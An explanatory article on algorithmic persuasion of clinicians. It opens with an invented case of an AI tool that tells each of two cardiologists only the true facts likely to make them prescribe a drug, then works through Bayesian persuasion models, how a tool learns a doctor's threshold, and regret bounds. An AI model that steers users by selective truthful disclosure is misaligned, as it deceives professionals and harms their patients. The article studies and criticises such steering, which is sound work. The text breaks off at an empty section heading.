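# Algorithmic persuasion of professionals: AI systems that tailor messages to a clinician's inferred beliefs

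## What is algorithmic persuasion, and why does it matter when the recipient is a professional?

Algorithmic persuasion is the use of software to choose messages that will change a person's beliefs or decisions. Shopping sites, political campaigns and news platforms have used it on consumers and voters for years. Professionals now get a growing share of their information from AI systems, and a system that answers a doctor's questions is well placed to learn what that doctor believes and values. It could use that knowledge to explain the evidence better, or to select the evidence most likely to lead the doctor to prescribe a particular drug.

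Suppose two cardiologists treating the same 74-year-old man with heart failure each ask the same AI tool whether to add a new drug. In the drug's main trial, 8 in 100 patients who took it were hospitalised over two years, compared with 10 in 100 on placebo. The drug did not reduce deaths. Three in 100 patients who took it had a dangerous drop in blood pressure, compared with 1 in 100 on placebo, and hardly anyone in the trial was over 70. The tool has estimated from each doctor's past questions that one trusts large trials and the other worries about how much treatment disrupts a patient's life. It tells the first doctor that a large randomised trial found a fifth fewer patients were hospitalised on the drug. It tells the second that patients on the drug were more likely to stay at home, and that treatment involves one tablet a day and no extra blood tests. Both answers are true, but neither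 mentions blood pressure, deaths or the age of the trial's patients, and both doctors prescribe the drug.

The case is invented, but economists have terms for its parts. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with two players. The *sender* chooses the messages. In the example, this is the company behind the tool, or the tool itself acting on the objective the company gave it. The *recipient* is the person whose decision the messages are meant to influence, here each cardiologist. The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision, here whether this patient would benefit from the drug, and the sender knows more about it than the recipient does. The recipient's *type* is the set of beliefs, values and habits that determines how he or she responds to a message. In the model, type affects both how likely the recipient thinks it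 is that the state is good and how much he or she would gain from acting in any given state. Two doctors may therefore disagree about a drug because one expects it to work more often, or because one minds the side effects more.

The last component is the *message policy*, the sender's rule for which message to send to each type of recipient in each state. The sender that Harris and colleagues study wants the same action in every state, much as a manufacturer wants the sale whether or not the product suits the buyer. They also explain why such a sender would want to learn the recipient's type. A policy designed without that knowledge works on a wider range of people, but it benefits the sender less than one fitted to the recipient.

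*Honest information provision* means giving the evidence that helps the recipient decide well, whichever decision it leads to. A tool that did this would have told both cardiologists about the admissions, the deaths, the blood pressure and the missing over-70s. They might still have disagreed about what to do, since one may care more about avoiding a hospital stay and the other about avoiding a fall at home.

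Communication researchers use the term algorithmic persuasion more broadly. Zarouali, Boerman and colleagues (2022), in *The algorithmic persuasion framework in online communication*, apply it to any deliberate attempt to influence people through online communication in which algorithms decide who sees what. This includes an ordinary list of recommended products as well as the cardiologists' tool. Two of their points also apply to the narrower case. The first is that the recipient does not have to recognise the attempt, because persuasion is defined by the sender's intent. The second is that a feedback loop forms, in which a person's reaction to one message becomes data for choosing the next. If the second cardiologist ignores the remark about tablets and asks about safety, the tool can revise its estimate before it answers. Zarouali and colleagues regard this loop as the main difference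 between algorithmic and traditional persuasion. But a good sales representative also learns from a doctor's reactions, so the difference may lie in speed, memory and reach.

### Adapting form, informing and steering

"Tailoring" is a loose word, and people use it for at least three activities that deserve different verdicts.

One kind of tailoring changes only the form of an answer. A cardiologist gets a trial's findings in the specialty's abbreviations, a family doctor gets the abbreviations spelled out, and a doctor between two appointments gets a short version. The facts that bear on the decision are the same for all three. Few people would object to this, and a tool that didn't do it would be less useful.

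The short version, however, cannot hold everything, so the tool has to select. If the aim is to help the reader decide, it should include the facts that could change a good decision about this patient. The absence of older people from the trial belongs near the top for a man of 74, but the tool can leave it out for a woman of 55. Information about the doctor can serve the same aim. If a cardiologist's past questions suggest a habit of overlooking low blood pressure, the tool should put the blood pressure figure first.

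Steering means moving a recipient towards a decision that the sender has chosen in advance. A tool that steers doctors towards prescribing a drug selects the facts most likely to get each one to prescribe it. It doesn't need to tailor its answer for a cardiologist who overlooks low blood pressure, but it gives one who worries about it an answer about something else. The same estimate of a doctor's beliefs can have other uses, so making the estimate is not in itself the problem. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) summarises a framework for AI personalisation by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, which likewise separates gathering personal information from the strategies for using it.

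A sender can influence someone without hiding much. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a paper on the computational difficulty of persuasion, defines "informational persuasion" as selectively disclosing private information, or framing public information with a story or a model, to raise someone's belief in a chosen claim. Framing matters a good deal in medicine, where journals publish the big trials. Any cardiologist could look this one up, but the tool controls the version that a busy person reads first.

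Framing also blurs the line between form and content. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, a benchmark for misleading but truthful AI writing, list five choices that can tilt a message made only of true statements:

- which facts go in;
- how much space each one gets;
- which ones come first;
- whether exact numbers survive;
- how the wording colours them.

Several of these look like matters of style. "A fifth fewer patients going into hospital" and "two fewer in every hundred" can describe the same result, and a tool might use the first phrase because it is shorter or because it makes the effect sound bigger. Giannouris and colleagues give the example of describing a cost of up to $8,900 as "just $8,900", which changes the impression without changing the number.

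One way to distinguish informing from steering is to hold the facts fixed and vary the instruction. A model summarises one set of facts, some favourable and some adverse, under a neutral instruction. It then summarises them again in the role of an institution with a goal, such as raising uptake. Any systematic difference between the two summaries comes from the role and the goal, since nothing else has changed. An outsider with access to the system can therefore check whether it is informing or steering. The test assumes that the neutral summary is a fair baseline, but a model can have leanings of its own that appear in both versions.

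A doctor who reads a single answer is much less able to detect steering, because an honest tool that was short of space might have written exactly what the first cardiologist read. Detecting it requires examining the tool's message policy by comparing answers across doctors and across patients. The two cardiologists would notice nothing unless they happened to compare screens. A tool that informs changes its advice with the patient, while one that steers changes its arguments with the doctor and keeps suggesting the same decision. The suggestion might also stay the same because the drug suits nearly everyone, so this pattern is only a reason to look further.

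Steering can have a good aim. A hospital that wants its doctors to follow a sound guideline, and sends each of them the argument most likely to work, has chosen the decision in advance, just as a drug company might. Giannouris and colleagues allow for a more open approach, in which an institution makes its recommendation transparently and still presents the evidence faithfully. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and whether the hospital's less open approach counts depends on the definition.

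### Why professionals differ from consumers

When a tailored answer persuades a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, the patient bears the harm. A consumer misled by a tailored advertisement pays for the product and lives with it, and can learn from regretting the purchase. This kind of correction is weaker when the person persuaded is a doctor. The patient cannot object to a message they never saw, and the doctor may not learn from the result, because one patient's fainting or hospital admission is weak evidence about whether the prescription was a mistake.

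Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. In the cardiologists' case, patients would learn little from that disclosure, because both cardiologists could truthfully say they had consulted an AI tool without being able to say what it had left out.

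Professionals are also a small group whose decisions direct a great deal of spending. The United States has roughly a million physicians, and each makes decisions for hundreds or thousands of people, so changing one physician's habit affects every similar patient. A seller can therefore justify putting far more effort into persuading one cardiologist than one shopper. The cardiologist is also easy to identify. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, requires US users to sign up with the number that the federal government issues to each licensed provider, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The tool is free to clinicians because drug companies advertise on it. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* notes that OpenEvidence's privacy policy lets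 it tailor those advertisements to a user's specialty and interests. The company's chief executive says that advertisements and answers are always separate.

The safety of clinical decision support also depends on the user's expertise. This software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, and the usual reassurance is that a qualified person reads the output before anyone acts on it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out that this relies heavily on physicians, whom developers expect to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though the models cannot reliably signal where their knowledge ends. They add that high accuracy can increase the risk, because people who find a tool right most of the time stop catching its errors.

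They are concerned with honest mistakes. Steering would test the same safeguard differently, because a reviewing doctor looks mainly for statements that are false or out of place, and a steering message need not contain any. If the sender has also estimated what a particular doctor tends to question, it can avoid those points, so the check fails for the doctors whose objections it predicts best.

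However, one would expect clinicians to be harder to persuade than shoppers. A cardiologist, unlike most shoppers, already knows a lot about the subject, can read the trial report, has colleagues to ask and can lose a licence over bad decisions. Whether this makes clinicians harder to persuade has to be tested in experiments. The argument is weakest when doctors ask about subjects outside their own field, which they often do.

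The same concerns apply in other professions. A judge who reads an AI summary of the case law makes decisions that affect the parties, a financial adviser invests clients' savings, and an official who grants licences or awards contracts acts for the public. Scientific reviewers decide which papers a field will read, and a system already exists to help persuade them. *Dancing in Chains* (He and Lyu, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, which helps authors respond to peer reviewers' criticisms. It models the reviewer's state of mind, chooses a persuasion strategy to suit, and writes a reply that draws on evidence. Reviewers know that authors want their papers accepted and can discount what they read, but a doctor who consults a reference tool has no such warning. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies have long had reason to study how doctors decide and where AI tools have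 spread quickly.

### How many clinicians use AI tools

The best figures on clinicians' use of AI come from a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, which examined questions that US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had put to OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about 950,000 clinicians sent some 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries. Treatment and management came up much more often than diagnosis, which made up 13.9%, and treatment is also where a seller has most to gain.

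Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, adds that 556,200 of the clinicians in the study were physicians. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, and the share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most, at about two and a half times what their share of the workforce would predict. The study measured only use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or changed anyone's treatment. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. The company told NBC News in the spring of 2026 that about 650,000 US physicians used the service. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a user, and the study's lower, published figure is safer to rely on.

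Surveys cover more tools but depend on doctors' own reports. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of doctors said they had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in the 2024 survey. The headline figure of 81% counts "any awareness or use" of AI.

The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of respondents reported, three times the share of two years earlier. Only 17% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis. The first figure matters more for persuasion because whoever or whatever writes a summary selects the facts the reader sees.

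Use has probably grown since then. In a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, more than half of physicians said they use AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Clinical AI tools receive millions of clinical questions a week, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). All these figures are for the United States.

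The tools are also moving closer to where doctors write their orders. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenEvidence offered all US hospitals and health systems free integration with their electronic health records. These records contain prescriptions as well as patient histories, so any sender with access to them could see which decision followed each message.

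## How can a sender who tells no lies shift an expert's decision?

Everything the two cardiologists read was true, but neither knew what the tool had left out. In theory, the method can also work on a doctor who knows what the tool is for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a recipient who knows what the sender wants, knows how it chooses its messages, and draws only the conclusions that the evidence supports. It proves that a sender can often move even this person towards the decision the sender prefers.

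In one example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report whatever turns up. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor gets the judge to convict six in ten defendants, even though the judge knows that seven in ten are innocent. In this kind of model, which economists call *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits to a message policy and the recipient updates correctly on each message.

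### The model step by step

Suppose a drug company gives clinicians a free tool that predicts which patients will benefit from its drug. The game then runs as follows.

1. The company and the clinician start from the same belief, the *prior*. Both know that 30 of every 100 patients with the condition will benefit, but not which 30.
2. The company commits to a message policy, and the clinician knows what the policy is. In practice the company might choose a blood test and the score above which the tool recommends the drug.
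3. The company learns the state, which here is whether a particular patient will benefit. The tool then shows the message that the policy prescribes.
4. The clinician revises the prior using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The result is the *posterior*.
5. The clinician decides whether to treat. The company earns the same amount from every treatment, whether or not the drug helps.

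Bayes' rule puts one limit on the company. Over many patients, the clinician's posteriors must average to the prior, 0.3, so if some messages raise the estimate, others must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit, since every set of posteriors that averages to the prior has some policy that produces it. The company therefore can't raise the clinician's average estimate, but it can choose which patients' estimates to raise.

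### What the company gains from one clinician

A clinician's *threshold* is the probability of benefit at which they start to treat. It reflects how they weigh the harm of needless treatment against the benefit of effective treatment. A cautious clinician might have a threshold of 0.6. With no information, she treats nobody, because the probability that a patient will benefit is only 0.3. Under *full disclosure*, where the tool shows exactly who will benefit, she treats 30 patients in 100.

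The company's best policy is to show "treat" for all 30 patients who will benefit and for 20 of the 70 who won't, and "don't treat" for the other 50. A clinician who sees "treat" knows that 30 of the 50 patients with that message will benefit. The probability of benefit is 30/50 = 0.6, so she treats all 50. If the company added a 21st patient who won't benefit, the probability would fall to 30/51, or about 0.59, and she would treat none of them. The posteriors still average to the prior of 0.3, since half the patients are at 0.6 and half at 0.

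To find the best policy in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow use a geometric method called concavification. In symbols, the most the sender can earn is

V(p) = max Σ τ(q) · v(q), subject to Σ τ(q) · q = p

where p is the prior, q is a posterior, τ(q) is the share of patients who end up with that posterior, and v(q) is what the sender earns from a recipient who holds it. The sender chooses τ.

A graph of the company's payoff against the clinician's belief illustrates the formula. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.6, where it jumps to 1. A string stretched over the top of the graph would rise in a straight line from 0 to the corner at 0.6 and then run level. Its height at the prior is the best average payoff the company can achieve. At the prior of 0.3, the height is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so 50 patients in 100 are treated. The two ends of the slope, at beliefs of 0 and 0.6, are the posteriors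 that the best policy produces. Whenever the prior is below the threshold, the share of patients treated under this policy is the prior divided by the threshold.

The sender gains because the clinician's prescribing jumps once her belief is high enough. If her prescribing instead rose in proportion to her belief, so that she treated 30% of patients at a belief of 0.3 and 60% at 0.6, she would treat 30 in 100 under any messaging policy, because her beliefs always average 0.3. Many medical decisions do involve a jump, since a patient either gets the prescription or doesn't.

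The best policy is hard to criticise from the outside for two reasons. First, the company could print "60% of patients with this result benefit" under every "treat" message, and anyone who checked the figure against outcomes would find it correct. Second, the tool advises against the drug for half of all patients, which makes its "treat" messages believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare it to a car salesman who tells some customers that a model isn't for them. A seller's best policy can thus avoid the suspicion that recommending the same drug for every patient would raise. All of the tool's errors still favour the drug. It never advises against the drug for a patient who would benefit, but 20 patients in 100 take it without benefit.

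### What it is worth to know the clinician's threshold

Suppose a second, equally common type of clinician is keener on the drug and treats when the probability of benefit is at least 0.4. If the company knew it was dealing with such a clinician, it could show "treat" for the 30 patients who will benefit and for 45 who won't. The probability of benefit would be 30/75 = 0.4, so he would treat all 75.

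Suppose first that the company can't tell the two clinicians apart and has to use one policy for both. Under the looser policy, the keen clinician treats 75 patients and the cautious one treats none, an average of 37.5. Under the stricter one, designed for the cautious clinician, both treat 50. The stricter policy is the best common policy, and no mixture of the two does better. The graph of the company's payoff now steps up to a half at 0.4 and to 1 at 0.6, and the string runs straight from 0 to the upper corner, passing above the lower step.

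A company that knows each clinician's threshold gets 75 treatments per 100 patients from the keen clinician and 50 from the other, an average of 62.5. That is 12.5 more than it would get without knowing the thresholds. All the extra treatments come from the keen clinician, and none of the patients who receive them benefits.

To count the cost, value each treated patient at the probability of benefit minus the clinician's threshold. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, use a payoff of this form. For the keen clinician it means that each patient who benefits counts for 0.6 and each needless treatment costs 0.4. The sums for 100 of his patients are:

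- full disclosure: 30 × 0.6 = 18, or 0.18 per patient;
- common policy: 30 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = 10, or 0.10 per patient;
- tailored policy: 30 × 0.6 − 45 × 0.4 = 0.

The cautious clinician values a success at 0.4 and a needless treatment at −0.6. She gains an average of 0.12 per patient under full disclosure but nothing under the company's policy, because the harm from 20 needless treatments (20 × 0.6 = 12) cancels the benefit of 30 successes (30 × 0.4 = 12).

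| Policy | Cautious clinician treats | Keen clinician treats | Average | Cautious clinician's gain | Keen clinician's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Best common policy | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tailored policies | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under tailoring, both clinicians do just as well by their own standards as they would without the tool. The tool has enough information to sort every patient correctly, but the company uses it only to increase sales. Full disclosure is best for the patients in this example whatever the clinician's threshold, because everyone who would benefit gets the drug and nobody else does. A company that disclosed everything would therefore not need to know the threshold.

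Tailoring doesn't always hurt clinicians. If more than two thirds of them were keen, the company's best common policy would be the looser one, which already gives keen clinicians no benefit. Learning each clinician's type would then let the company persuade the cautious ones as well, without making either type worse off by its own standards. Tailoring hurts recipients who would have benefited from a common policy made stricter to persuade someone harder to convince.

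The company can't get this advantage by asking clinicians for their thresholds. If the keen clinician knows what the question is for, he will say that his threshold is 0.6, because the stricter policy leaves him a gain of 0.10 and the looser one leaves him nothing. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that when the recipient has two possible actions and payoffs are linear, a sender that tailors its information to recipients' reports about themselves achieves nothing it couldn't achieve by telling everyone the same thing. Under these conditions, only a sender that learns the clinician's type without relying on his report can earn the extra profit. The result fails when there are more than two actions.

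Harris and colleagues analyse a sender who can put questions to a simulation of the recipient. In their example, the recipient is one of five types, some more receptive than others. A sender using a single policy for all five does best by aiming it at a type in the middle, because a stricter policy can persuade more types but persuades each of them less often. Asking the simulation one question that separates the three most receptive types from the other two raises the sender's expected payoff. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) shows that a sender can also learn types by trial and error over many encounters.

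Clinicians can differ in belief as well as in threshold. One who also treats at 0.6 may expect only 20 patients in 100 to benefit. The company then has to be more accurate to persuade her, and can get her to treat only one in six of the patients who won't benefit, about 12 of the 70. A clinician's scepticism therefore protects her patients somewhat, provided the company can't easily find out what would change her mind.

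### When the clinician can't rely on the policy

All of this assumes that the company sticks to its policy. If it could instead choose each message after learning about the patient, it would show "treat" for all 100, because it earns more when the clinician treats. The clinician would expect this, learn nothing from the message, keep a belief of 0.3 and treat nobody. Economists call communication without commitment *cheap talk*. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) explains that in the courtroom version, the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

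Cheap talk can be informative only if every message the sender uses gives it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the best one. The string over the graph therefore no longer gives the sender's best payoff. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes the replacement that the economists Lipnowski and Ravid found for a sender who wants the same action in every state. The best payoff is the height of the *quasiconcave envelope*, a curve that fills in any dips in the graph but doesn't bridge its upward steps. The company's graph has only upward steps, so its payoff at 0.3 is zero.

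If clinicians distrust the company, it sells nothing, and 30 patients in 100 miss a drug that would have helped them. The company would therefore like to be able to bind itself, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings in which senders can. One of their clearest examples is medical research, where leading biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling anyone, and companies must submit the design of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. The assumption that senders can bind themselves fits an AI tool less well, because even if the software applies one rule consistently, clinicians can't see the rule and the company can change it overnight.

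Kamenica and Lin also found that, with a finite number of states and actions and leaving aside special cases, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best policy involves randomising, which means sending different messages about patients in the same state. The company's policy does this by giving "treat" to 20 of the patients who won't benefit and "don't treat" to 50 others who are no different in any respect that matters. If a rule obliged the company to show the same message for all patients in the same state, its best remaining policy would be full disclosure, and both clinicians would treat 30. The rule would be hard to enforce, because real patients always differ in some detail that a company could claim was relevant.

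A clinician may not need to see the whole policy to trust it. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a sender who can secretly depart from its announced policy as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. They show that the sender has no reason to cheat if it earns the same from an action in every state. The drug company earns the same from every treated patient, so if it has to show "treat" for exactly 50 patients in 100, it gains nothing by swapping one patient for another. Publishing the share of patients for whom the tool recommends the drug would therefore be enough to make the company's policy believable. This would not protect patients, because that policy treats 20 of the 100 needlessly. A used-car dealer who would rather keep the good cars does have a reason to cheat, by selling bad cars in place of good ones. Buyers know this, so in Lin and Liu's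 example no car sells.

A company can also run a public experiment it has committed to, then run others in private and disclose only the results it likes. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. They cite a count of 4,209 trials whose sponsors owed results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which 40.9% met the one-year deadline. When the decision is only whether to treat, the possibility of hidden studies doesn't hurt the company. Its best policy leaves the clinician either certain that the drug won't work or already willing to prescribe it, so the company gains nothing from further evidence.

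The company's ability to run private studies matters more when the clinician has a middle option. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the clinician has three actions, which can be thought of as no drug, a low dose and a high dose. The low dose becomes worthwhile when the probability that the patient will benefit reaches 1/3, and the high dose at 2/3. The company's payoffs from the three actions are 0, 2 and 3. With a prior of 0.3, the company's best public trial leaves 90 patients in 100 at a probability of 1/3, just enough for the low dose. But the company could then privately find out which of the 90 will benefit and publish only the good results, to get those patients onto the high dose. A clinician who suspects this treats silence as bad news and may stop prescribing even the low dose. The company then earns less than it would if it could commit to running no private studies. This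 happens only when the clinician is sufficiently unsure how many extra studies the company could have run. If she knew the number, the company could show her all of them to prove it had hidden nothing.

### Clinicians who misjudge the evidence or have little time

Nobody applies Bayes' rule exactly, but small errors make little difference. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study recipients who choose an action that is only approximately the best. If each action is the only right one in some state, as it is here, the sender's best payoff neither rises nor falls much. The company can leave a margin by showing "treat" for 18 of the patients who won't benefit instead of 20. This raises the probability of benefit to 30/48, or about 0.63, and a slightly erratic clinician will still treat all 48. Chen and Lin found one exception, which is recipients who use a learning algorithm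 over many rounds to work out how to respond. A sender can sometimes do much better against them than against a perfect reasoner. This is a concern in medicine because doctors form their opinion of a tool gradually.

Clinicians who make large errors, such as following the advice without thinking about the policy at all, can do worse with the tool than without it. The company can show them "treat" for every patient, and they treat all 100. The cautious clinician's result is then 30 × 0.4 − 70 × 0.6 = −30, a loss of 0.30 per patient, and the keen clinician loses 0.10 per patient. A recipient who reasons correctly can't be made worse off, because she could always ignore the message. Kolotilin and colleagues show that such a recipient never does worse than with no information or better than with full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in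 the real world, this suggests that they aren't fully rational.

The model gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain from a clinician who knows the sender's policy and reasons well. Real clinicians rarely know the policy of the tool they use, so the limit may not apply to them.

A recipient's lack of time can lead the sender to provide more information. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the recipient has to spend effort to take in the message, and does so only if it is likely to be useful. The cautious clinician gains nothing from the company's best policy, so if reading the result takes her any time at all, she won't read it, and the company sells nothing. To persuade her to read it, the company has to make fewer needless recommendations. With 18 instead of 20, her gain is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.012 per patient, enough to justify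 a very small effort. Dall'Ara proves more generally that, under a common form of policy that reveals low states and lumps high ones together, the sender provides more information when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

This gives busy clinicians a little protection, but AI tools probably weaken it. An answer that arrives in seconds, inside software the clinician already has open, can be worth reading even if it contains very little of value.

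### Rival senders, uncertain senders and selection that helps

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when the judge is on the point of convicting, even a little more information would be useful to her. The same is true of the cautious clinician, who is undecided about each of the 50 patients she treats. Suppose a rival sender, an insurer, wants her to prescribe less, and its software identifies one of the 30 patients who are certain to benefit. Only 29 of the other 49 will benefit, a probability of 0.59, which is below the 0.6 at which she is undecided, so she treats one patient instead of 50.

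The company can respond by revealing more, and so can the insurer. The insurer can gain by splitting any group of patients whose probability of benefit is above 0.6 but below 1, and the company can gain by splitting any group whose probability is above 0 but below 0.6. The process stops only at full disclosure, when the clinician knows exactly who will benefit. Patients then get the best outcome, even though neither rival set out to inform her fully. But this depends on the rivals wanting opposite things, on both having the full evidence, and on the clinician seeing both messages. Two companies that sell similar drugs both want her to treat, so they have no reason to undo each other's selection. A clinician who relies on one tool doesn't see a rival's message.

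The example also assumed that the company knows exactly who will benefit, which no real company does. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. The sender then chooses how precisely to report that result. A less informative test limits how far the sender can shift decisions. Suppose the best available test picks out 40 patients with a 60% chance of benefit and leaves 60 with a 10% chance. With the cautious clinician, the company's best option is to report the result in full, and she treats 40. With the keen clinician, it can still add about 27 patients from the low group before the average probability of benefit falls to 0.4, so he treats 67, compared with 75 when the company knew everything. Better prediction makes a tool more useful to clinicians, but it also gives a seller more scope to influence their decisions.

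A sender sometimes has private information before it decides what to test. A company with promising early data may choose a different trial from one with doubts, so the choice of trial is itself informative. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) shows that the recipient can expect to benefit from the sender's private information if experiments are free, but may not benefit if they are costly, as trials are.

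When nobody knows for certain who will benefit, full disclosure is not necessarily best for patients. One reason is that a clinician who receives every detail may read none of it. Dall'Ara points to a separate line of research on benevolent senders who must account for the recipient's limited attention. Such a sender leaves out some details so that the recipient notices the facts that matter.

The other reason is that the clinician's threshold may be wrong for the patient. Suppose the best test finds 10 patients who will certainly benefit from treatment, 40 who have an even chance of benefiting, and 50 who certainly won't benefit. If a hospital shows a cautious clinician the full result, she treats only the first 10. If the hospital's tool instead shows only "treat" for everyone in the first two groups, their average probability of benefit is 30/50 = 0.6, and she treats all 50. But suppose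 the patients would accept treatment at a probability of 0.4, because they mind the side effects less than she does. The blurred message then raises the average gain per patient, measured by the patients' standard, from 0.06 to 0.10.

The hospital has used the same method as the drug company, and the same number of patients are treated. The method helps here only if the hospital is right about what patients want. If patients share the clinician's treatment threshold of 0.6, the blurred message lowers their gain from 0.04 per patient to zero.

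## How does a system learn what a clinician believes?

In the drug company example, knowing each clinician's threshold led to 12.5 extra treatments per 100 patients, but the company couldn't get that advantage by asking clinicians. A tool can instead try different messages and record which ones work, or infer clinicians' views from what they write. It can also adapt to clinicians without anyone planning it, if its developers train it on users' approval. All three approaches work by predicting how a clinician will respond, which can require much less information than working out what the clinician believes.

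### Learning from responses

Suppose the company knows that every clinician has a threshold of either 0.4 or 0.6, but not who has which. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender in this position who plays the persuasion game over many rounds, each time with a recipient of unknown type. The types can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the sender. Under *full feedback*, the sender learns the recipient's type after each round. Under *partial feedback*, the sender sees only the recipient's action, much as a tool might see whether a prescription followed its advice.

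Castiglioni and colleagues show that the sender can ignore nearly all of the infinitely many policies it could choose. In the drug example, the only posteriors worth producing are 0 and 1, where the clinician is certain, and 0.4 and 0.6, where one type of clinician changes her decision. Since posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, this leaves three basic policies: the looser one, the stricter one and full disclosure. The company only has to learn which of the three works best.

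*Regret* measures how well a sender learns. It is the payoff the sender would have earned by using the best single policy from the start, minus what it actually earned:

R(T) = max Σ u(φ, kₜ) − Σ u(φₜ, kₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, kₜ is the recipient's type in round t, φₜ is the policy the sender used in that round, and u is the sender's expected payoff. The maximum is over all fixed policies φ.

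If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the sender loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning, so it has learned nothing. If regret grows with the square root of T, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total loss and halves the average loss per round. In that case, ignoring constant factors, the company would lose about 100 treatments over 10,000 rounds (1 in 100) and about 1,000 over a million rounds (1 in 1,000).

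Castiglioni and colleagues achieved the square-root rate under full feedback. Under partial feedback, their algorithm's regret grew as T to the power 4/5, which is about 1,585 treatments over 10,000 rounds. Bernasconi and colleagues later achieved the square-root rate under partial feedback too, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The sender can therefore learn enough by watching what clinicians do, without being told their types.

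A company can have low regret without tailoring its messages, because regret compares its results with those of the best *single* policy. If the two types of clinician are equally common and the company can't recognise anyone, that policy is the stricter one, with 50 treatments per 100 patients. To reach 62.5, the company has to recognise returning clinicians. A tool with individual log-ins can learn separately about each user, and the best single policy for a keen clinician is the looser one.

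A tool can also learn one consistent clinician's threshold quickly. If the threshold lies between 0.3 and 1, the tool can first send a "treat" message that makes the probability of benefit 0.65. Her response rules out half the range, and the next message can halve what is left. Seven responses narrow the range to about half a percentage point.

This assumes that the clinician thinks only about her current patient, as recipients do in all these models. If she knew the tool was learning from her, she would have a reason to reject some good recommendations so that it would overestimate how strict she is, but few clinicians are likely to think of doing this.

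### When the best policy is hard to compute

Finding the best policy can be much harder than learning about recipients. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no algorithm can drive average regret to zero while keeping computing time per round manageable as the problem grows, unless fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The difficulty remains even if the sender knows that all types are equally common. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) proves a similar result for a sender with many recipients at once, when each extra person who complies is worth more to the sender than the last or when only the number who comply matters.

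These results give clinicians limited protection because they concern the worst cases among problems with many states, actions and types, while a decision about one drug can be simple enough to solve by hand. Harris and colleagues give a fast method for yes-or-no decisions in which states can be ordered from worse to better and recipients from more sceptical to more receptive. The method can get as close to the sender's best possible payoff as the sender likes.

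Letting recipients report their own types also removes the difficulty. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, call this *type reporting*. The sender publishes a menu of message policies, one for each type, and the recipient picks one before the sender learns the state. The menu is *incentive compatible* if every type does at least as well with the policy meant for it as with any other.

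A menu simplifies the problem because each policy addresses only one type. Without a menu, a message may need a separate recommendation for every possible type. With three actions and ten types, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such messages. With a menu, each of the ten policies needs only three messages, or 30 in all. The sender can find the best menu by linear programming, a fast, standard method. Bernasconi and colleagues show that a sender can combine menus with learning and keep the square-root rate and a manageable computing time.

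In a clinical tool, the menu might be a setting that lets doctors choose to hear about new drugs early or only once the evidence is strong. Doctors would see the setting as a convenience, but their choice would also reveal their type. Kolotilin and colleagues' result implies that such a menu can help the company only when doctors are choosing among more than two treatments or doses.

### Learning with less prior knowledge

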